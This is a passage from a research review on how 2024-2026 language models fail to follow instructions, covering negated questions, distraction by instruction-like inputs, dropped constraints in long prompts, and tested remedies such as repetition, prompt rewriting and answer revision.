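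The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the rate fell from 61% for the smallest model to 37% for the largest, whereas size did not help in the older tests.

Some of these failures may be sensible guesses about what the user meant. Few people would want to know what is not the capital of Spain, and someone who received that question in a message might assume a typo and reply "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but such questions can still be unnatural. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would fail if a user plainly asked for a wrong answer and explained why.

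Their other findings are harder to explain as politeness towards a careless user. The more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated it, although a model that knows the right answer well should also know what to exclude. Yoon and colleagues then looked inside four of the models at cases where negation had worked. The word "not" had three effects:

- It weakened the attention heads that retrieve the original answer.
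- It strengthened heads that carry the type of answer, such as a city.
- It activated units that promote a favourite alternative, such as Paris.

The model therefore seems to make "Madrid" less likely and another answer more likely, rather than retrieving "Madrid" and then ruling it out. When the original answer has strong support, this may not be enough to stop the model from giving it. Models were especially likely to repeat their original answer when it was the one the question excluded.

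This agrees well with Rana's result for banned words, where the most expected word was also the hardest to suppress. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that models' internal responses to negation are consistent, but that models are much less accurate on negated prompts than on positive ones. These failures come more from the word "not" having too weak an effect than from models missing it.

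Models' judgements show a similar pattern. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), open-source models disagreed 80% of the time with statements that someone should not do something, such as rob a store, but endorsed the same kinds of action only 29% of the time when the statement was positive. Commercial models were close to the open-source ones on positive statements but handled negated ones much better.

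So 2026 models still tend to do a familiar task instead of the one requested, at least when a single small word marks the requested task as unusual.

### When the input looks like an instruction

The catalogue's "instance distraction" came from a detail in the input, such as the percentage that led GPT3-instruct to ask about profits instead of duration. An input that is itself a question or a command can distract a model more strongly. *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIM-Bench, a benchmark for this kind of distraction.

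Each of its 2,000 prompts asks the model to rewrite, proofread, translate or change the style of a text. The text is itself a task, such as a mathematics problem, a request for code or a passage followed by a question. The labels "Instruction:" and "Input:" separate the instruction from the text. If the instruction is to translate a mathematics problem, the model should give the same problem in the other language without solving it.

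GPT-4o judged the outputs by answering two or three yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the text was in French and still had all its answer options. The table gives the share of correct outputs, averaged over the four instructions.

| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 73% | 82% | 74% |
| Request for code | 73% | 67% | 61% |
| Multiple-choice science question | 38% | 61% | 49% |
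| Multiple-choice question that tests for social bias | 10% | 24% | 21% |
| Passage followed by a question | 19% | 2% | 5% |

In one case, GPT-4o was asked to correct the grammar of a request for a JavaScript function that reformats dates, and it wrote the function instead. In another, it was asked to rewrite a question about neighbours and a rummage sale in a casual tone, and it replied only with "A. The old-timer".

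These errors combine two failures from 2021, getting distracted by the input and reverting to a familiar task. GPT3-instruct made a similar mistake when it answered a question instead of naming the type of answer. There, as in DIM-Bench, the question was only material for another task, but questions are usually followed by answers. Instruction training could even strengthen this habit, because so many of its examples pair a question with an answer. GPT-4o scored lower than GPT-3.5 on passages with questions, which is consistent with this idea but doesn't establish it, because the two models differ in many ways.

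The scoring method may have lowered some of the scores. A translation that leaves out an answer option counts as a failure, even if the model never tried to answer the question. This could be one reason why models scored lower on multiple-choice questions than on mathematics problems, which also end in a question. The result for passages is more reliable. Hwang and colleagues read the failures and found that most were attempts to answer. The output lengths support this finding, since the passages averaged over 700 tokens under every instruction, while most outputs had fewer than 200.

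Longer passages made the problem worse. When told to translate, GPT-4o succeeded on 31% of passages averaging 362 tokens and 2% of those averaging 3,007. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the instruction gets too far from the question at the end. Distance is probably not the whole explanation, because putting the instruction after the input didn't help Llama-3.1-70B. Its success at translating requests for code fell from 82% to 8%, and it still failed on nearly all the passages.

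Unclear boundaries can't be the main cause either. When the researchers explicitly told Llama-3.1-70B to treat any question in the input as text and not to solve it, the model still translated only 13% of the passages with questions. Asking it to reason step by step raised the figure from zero to only 2%. A model trained to reason might do better than one merely prompted to, but DIM-Bench didn't test any such models.

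Instruction training had not removed the failure in any of the six models, and on passages with questions the failure was nearly universal. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are too old to give a failure rate for current models.

### Output formats and tasks with several steps

In the Turking Test, GPT-2 seldom produced the right kind of text. The models that Yoon and colleagues tested rarely failed in this way. When negation changed an answer, the new answer was of the right type 87% to 98% of the time, so a model that had to name something other than Madrid nearly always named a city.

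Models have also become better at following exact formats. InstructGPT struggled to write a set number of sentences. The average model in Vasileva's tests had no trouble with this when it was the only constraint, but the failure returned when there were others.

Reasoning models have introduced a new format problem, because they produce reasoning as well as an answer and the user wants only the answer. When Gemini 3.1 Pro left out its answer tags, for example, Vasileva's program could not separate the two.

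Today's models are harder to compare with those of 2021 on multi-step tasks. GPT3-instruct produced the pair of sentences with blanks only after the researchers split the task into several prompts. A reasoning model can write these intermediate steps itself, which should help with this failure. Reasoning models generally did better in IFScale, but asking for a plan made almost no difference in Vasileva's tests.

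These two tests measure something slightly different from the catalogue. Their constraints all apply to one text, whereas each step of the sentence-pair task had to use the result of the one before. Planning may help with sequential steps but not with simultaneous constraints. The tests therefore show that a plan does not make a model reliable at everything it has planned, but they can't show whether reasoning has removed the multi-step failure.

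## Which changes to a prompt or procedure reduce the failures?

Most of the remedies researchers have tested since 2021 are for dropped constraints. Some change the prompt by repeating the requirements, laying them out differently or rewriting them, and others correct the output afterwards. A successful remedy can suggest what caused the failure, but most remedies change several things at once, which makes the cause harder to tell.

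### Repeating earlier requirements

Repeating requirements helped when they were scattered through a long conversation. *MMMT-IF* used 71 conversations, each with up to six lasting requirements, such as starting every sentence with S or writing no more than four sentences. Listing all the requirements again at the end of the input raised scores by an average of 22.3 points.

With the list, the share of requirements followed rose from 47.3% to 73.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 64.7% to 85.6% for GPT-4o, and from 77.1% to 97.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude then followed almost all the requirements, so its earlier failures came mostly from not using those in earlier messages, rather than from being unable to follow them. Gemini still missed about a quarter, so finding the requirements was only part of its problem. The list also gathered the requirements in one place and put them right before the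 answer, and the experiment doesn't show which of these changes mattered.

More recent models may need this less. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations with 4 to 10 user messages and up to three checkable constraints. Models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones, and conversation length had no detectable effect. But most models passed only about a third as many tasks with three constraints as with one. A strong model had written the earlier replies, however, and if those replies followed the constraints, they may have served as reminders.

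According to *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, repeating the whole prompt does not lengthen the answer or slow the response, because a model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel.

### A reminder alongside a second task

Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, studied how a second task affects whether models meet a format requirement. Mittal took 90 writing requests from IFEval, each with a requirement such as writing only in capital letters, and added a second task to each. Mittal then tried a changed prompt with a reminder. The table shows how often three models met the requirement with the ordinary prompt and then with the changed one.

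| Added task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Trivia question | 82.2% → 93.3% | 83.0% → 92.2% | 87.8% → 92.2% |
| Multiple-choice question | 82.0% → 94.8% | 77.4% → 92.2% | 86.2% → 93.3% |
| One maths problem | 83.6% → 94.8% | 78.5% → 91.5% | 81.9% → 90.0% |
| Five maths problems | 66.7% → 92.6% | 72.2% → 100% | 70.4% → 98.1% |
| News article to summarise | 77.5% → 98.4% | 78.9% → 100% | 86.8% → 100% |

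Mittal summarises the loss from the added task as 2% to 21%, although the detailed results range from 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. With the changed prompt, the models met the requirement 90% to 100% of the time, which was often a higher rate than with no added task.

Requirements about the end of the answer were among the worst affected. With one maths problem added, DeepSeek gave a required closing phrase 50 percentage points less often, and the other two models 17 points less often. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words hardly fell. There were only six requests for each type of requirement, so these figures are rough.

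Mittal's result is about when in its answer a model has to carry out a requirement, which can differ from where the requirement appears in the prompt. For example, a user can put the request for a closing phrase in the first line of a prompt, and the model still has to act on it last. The result therefore isn't evidence that models neglect the last items in a list.

Mittal compares the failures to human lapses of prospective memory, such as forgetting to post a letter on the way home, but many of them could instead be disagreements about what the requirement covers. One user asked for a rap song about Alexander the Great that finished with "Peace!" and no words after it, and then for a summary of a news article. o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary the user had asked for. The checking program counted this as a failure because the whole response did not end with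 "Peace!", so it looks like a case of running on.

Mittal read 187 failures in which the model had done the added task correctly. In 169 of them, by the paper's definitions, the model followed the requirement in only part of the response. "Forgetting" is too strong a word for many of these failures, though ambiguity can't explain all of them, because some requirements clearly applied to the entire reply.

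The remedy changed several things about the prompt at once, and Mittal acknowledges that the experiment does not separate their effects. The new prompt put the requirement by itself under a heading in capital letters and ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions. It also dropped the original writing request, which gave the model only one task and left little doubt about which part of the response the requirement covered.

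In another experiment, Mittal tested the reminder by itself, using prompts with one to five constraints and up to three maths problems. It raised the average joint rate by 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. In some combinations the reminder lowered the rate by 20 points or more, but each combination had only ten prompts. Many scores were already near 100% without the reminder, so they had little room to improve. Still, the small gains suggest that the reminder was not the main reason for the large recovery in the first experiment.

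Following a format can also make a model worse at the task itself. With the changed prompt, accuracy on a single maths problem was 3 to 11 percentage points lower than without any format requirement. Mittal highlights a much larger fall for o4-mini, from 93% to 27%, but the 93% is for one problem without a format requirement and the 27% is for three problems with the requirement.

### Twenty instructions in one prompt

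In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) tested a remedy for prompts with many more requirements. They wrote 24 instructions on format, length, wording, structure, reasoning and content, and used the 22 that a program could check. Each prompt asked for advice and contained 1 to 20 of these instructions, chosen at random. The table shows the average per-constraint rate.

| Model | 1 instruction | 5 | 16 | 20 |
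|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 83% | 62% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 82% | 54% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 85% | 26% | 20% |

Anand and Chattaraj kept combinations of instructions that contradict each other, because real prompts can contain them. The instruction with the most conflicts is to answer in valid JSON, a strict data format that programs can read. It conflicts with nine others, including those that require bullet points, section headings or an opening "Answer:". Given one prompt with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini returned 29 words of valid JSON and so failed four of the other instructions, including those for a final "Summary:" line and a heading for assumptions.

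Which instruction a model gives up can therefore greatly affect its score. Suppose a prompt has 20 instructions, including one to return JSON, the nine that this rules out, and two contradictory word limits. A model that returns JSON can follow at most 10 of the 20. According to the paper's list of impossible pairs, a model that ignores the JSON instruction could follow at least 16. No response could satisfy more than 16 to 18 instructions in any set of 20, so part of the fall in the table was unavoidable. But GPT-5-mini followed only about four, far below even the limit of 10 for a model that returns JSON.

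Anand and Chattaraj also tested all 231 pairs of instructions to find those that are possible together but that models still fail. For instructions A and B, they calculated:

interaction = P(A and B both followed) − P(A followed alone) × P(B followed alone)

A negative value means that the two instructions interfere with each other. Excluding the 15 impossible pairs, 26 of 216 pairs (12%) clearly interfered for Claude. The exact figure is doubtful because it falls just outside the paper's confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%. Claude always wrote exactly five bullet points or a section of assumptions when given only one of these instructions, but never did both when given the two together. It may have put the assumptions in bullet points too, which would have made more than five.

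Interference between pairs doesn't explain why GPT-5-mini did so much worse than the others. It had the fewest interfering pairs, 23, yet the lowest rate with 20 instructions.

### Rewriting the prompt in one call

Anand and Chattaraj's remedy is to have Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite the instructions before the target model receives them. The rewriting prompt tells Claude to:

1. Group the instructions by type, with reasoning first and format last.
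2. Merge instructions that overlap.
3. Add a note to any two that conflict, saying which has priority.
4. Present the result as a numbered checklist.
5. End with a line telling the model to verify every constraint.

Claude must not add or remove any constraints. This takes one call per set of instructions, and a developer can reuse the result for every question.

Across prompts with 8 to 20 instructions, the rewrite raised GPT-5-mini's per-constraint success rate by 11.0 points and Gemini's by 3.3. Claude's rate fell by 1.2 points, well within the margin of error. To find out why the rewrite worked, the researchers also tried lengthening the original prompt without rewriting it, and only sorting its instructions by type. The table gives the results for 20 instructions.

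| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.7% | 45.3% | 20.4% |
| Rewritten | 56.0% | 50.3% | 32.2% |
| Lengthened only | 48.6% | 48.2% | 21.2% |
| Reordered only | 50.1% | 46.3% | 21.4% |

Reordering gained only about one point for each of the two weaker models, so most of GPT-5-mini's improvement must have come from something else in the rewrite. Reordering lowered Claude's rate by more than 12 points. The new order put length and format last, the two types that models followed least often in long lists. This is nearly the reverse of the hard-to-easy order that Zeng and colleagues found best, so the poor result for reordering does not contradict theirs.

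The experiment does not test the merging, the priority notes and the checklist separately. Priority notes could matter a lot in a benchmark with so many contradictions, since a note to give up JSON makes it possible to follow several other instructions. In that case, the gain would come from giving up a better instruction. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that a strong model already works out how the instructions fit together, while a weaker one needs the prompt to do it.

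Nine models from three companies showed a similar pattern, where models with lower original rates generally gained more (a correlation of −0.85). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the gain is the new rate minus the original one. If a model's original rate is too low by chance, its gain is automatically too high. Each model also had only one run.

After the rewrite, GPT-5-mini still failed about two-thirds of its instructions, and the researchers did not compare the rewrite with a prompt written by a competent person. Rewording cannot make contradictory instructions compatible. The researchers propose a future version that would drop the less important of two contradictory instructions and tell the user, which seems better than letting the model choose silently.

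### Spelling out requirements and changing their layout

*Enhancing LLM Instruction Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added an explicit list of requirements to each of 500 requests. For a request to choose an appealing title for a post, the requirements were that the output be a post title, be appealing and suit the post. The average compliance score rose from 81.9% to 91.6% for Mixtral-8x7B and from 82.6% to 91.5% for Llama 3.1 8B, both fairly small models.

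This is a large gain for such a simple change, but the researchers made the list from the questions that a judge model used to score the responses, so the models had in effect been given the marking scheme. The gain still suggests that the models could meet many requirements they had missed when the request only implied them.

In a second stage, several models repeatedly edited the list by rephrasing, splitting, merging or reordering its items. This added about five more points. But Purpura and colleagues kept whichever version scored highest, and scores varied between attempts, so the average would have risen somewhat even if the edits had no effect.

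The layout of a list seems to matter much less. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models 10 to 160 rules for an essay, laid out as plain lines, running prose, a table, or markdown (a simple notation for headings and bullets). With 40 or 80 rules, switching between plain lines and prose changed the per-constraint rate by at most 1.1 points for four of the five models.

Gemini Flash was the exception, doing 18.1 points worse with prose at 40 rules and 10.7 points worse at 80. Many of the affected responses contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's private check of the rules. The layout apparently made the model return the wrong text, which is a different problem from missing individual rules. No layout was best for every model. At 160 rules, one of the two Qwen models did 4.8 points worse with markdown than with plain lines.

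Eliav also compared putting the rules in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, with putting them in the user's message. With 160 rules, the user's message was better by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for the larger Qwen model, but worse by 8.7 for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for the smaller Qwen model. The placement made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. A developer would have to test both places on their own model.

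### Correcting the answer afterwards

A developer can also leave the prompt unchanged and ask the model to revise its answer. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, IBM, 2025) tested this on 538 requests, each with 2 to 10 instructions that did not directly contradict each other. In the most effective practical method, the model rewrites its first answer five times and a judge model picks the version that seems to follow the most instructions.

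The largest gain was 7 points with two instructions and 4 points with ten. Llama-3.3-70B, the best of the five models, rose from 66% to 70% with ten instructions. It reached 75% when exact checking programs chose among the rewrites instead of the judge. The model had therefore often written a better version that the judge, which was right only 73% of the time, did not pick. Programs are the better choice for requirements they can check.

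Rewriting an answer worked better than generating five new ones, perhaps because a rewrite can keep what was already right. This fits Vasileva's finding that extra attempts tend to fail on the same prompts. The gain from rewriting was slightly smaller when the model was told why its answer had broken an instruction.

Elder and colleagues also looked for reasons why models follow a smaller share of the instructions in longer lists. They tested instructions in pairs and gave each list a "conflict score", which averaged 0.24 for two instructions and 2.03 for ten. They suggest that increasing conflict explains part of the decline. But the score is the total failures for all the pairs divided by the number of instructions, and each instruction belongs to one pair in a list of two but nine in a list of ten. The averages per pair are 0.24 and 0.23, so conflict within each pair did not increase with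 list length.

The score also counts every response that breaks at least one of the two instructions, so an instruction that is hard on its own raises the score even if it doesn't conflict with the other. The formula that Anand and Chattaraj use avoids this by comparing the joint result with each instruction's success on its own.

An instruction's position in the list had no consistent effect. When the researchers shuffled the instructions, models generally followed those in the middle at least as well as the first or last. This agrees with Vasileva's result for lists of similar length. Moving one requirement within a short list is therefore unlikely to reliably reduce failures.

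### How the advice from 2021 compares

Eliav's results suggest that putting requirements on separate lines, as Mishra and colleagues advised, now makes little difference to most models by itself. Changes to the content help more, such as spelling out a hidden requirement or saying which of two conflicting instructions has priority. Rewording simple prohibitions as positive requirements also seems less necessary than it did in 2021, since the models in Mittal's study hardly ever broke a ban on commas, even when given other tasks.

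The 2021 advice to split complex tasks is harder to apply when one text must meet several constraints, because the separate results then have to be merged. Elder and colleagues had the model make a separate rewrite for each broken instruction and then merge them. This took much more computation than a single repair and improved the result only slightly. Mittal recommends separate prompts for complicated formats but did not test them.

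These newer studies offer less help with copying the instruction and running on past the answer. Elder and colleagues did tell the model to put its rewritten answer between two tags, which lets software discard anything outside them, such as an unwanted introduction or follow-up task, if the model uses the tags correctly.
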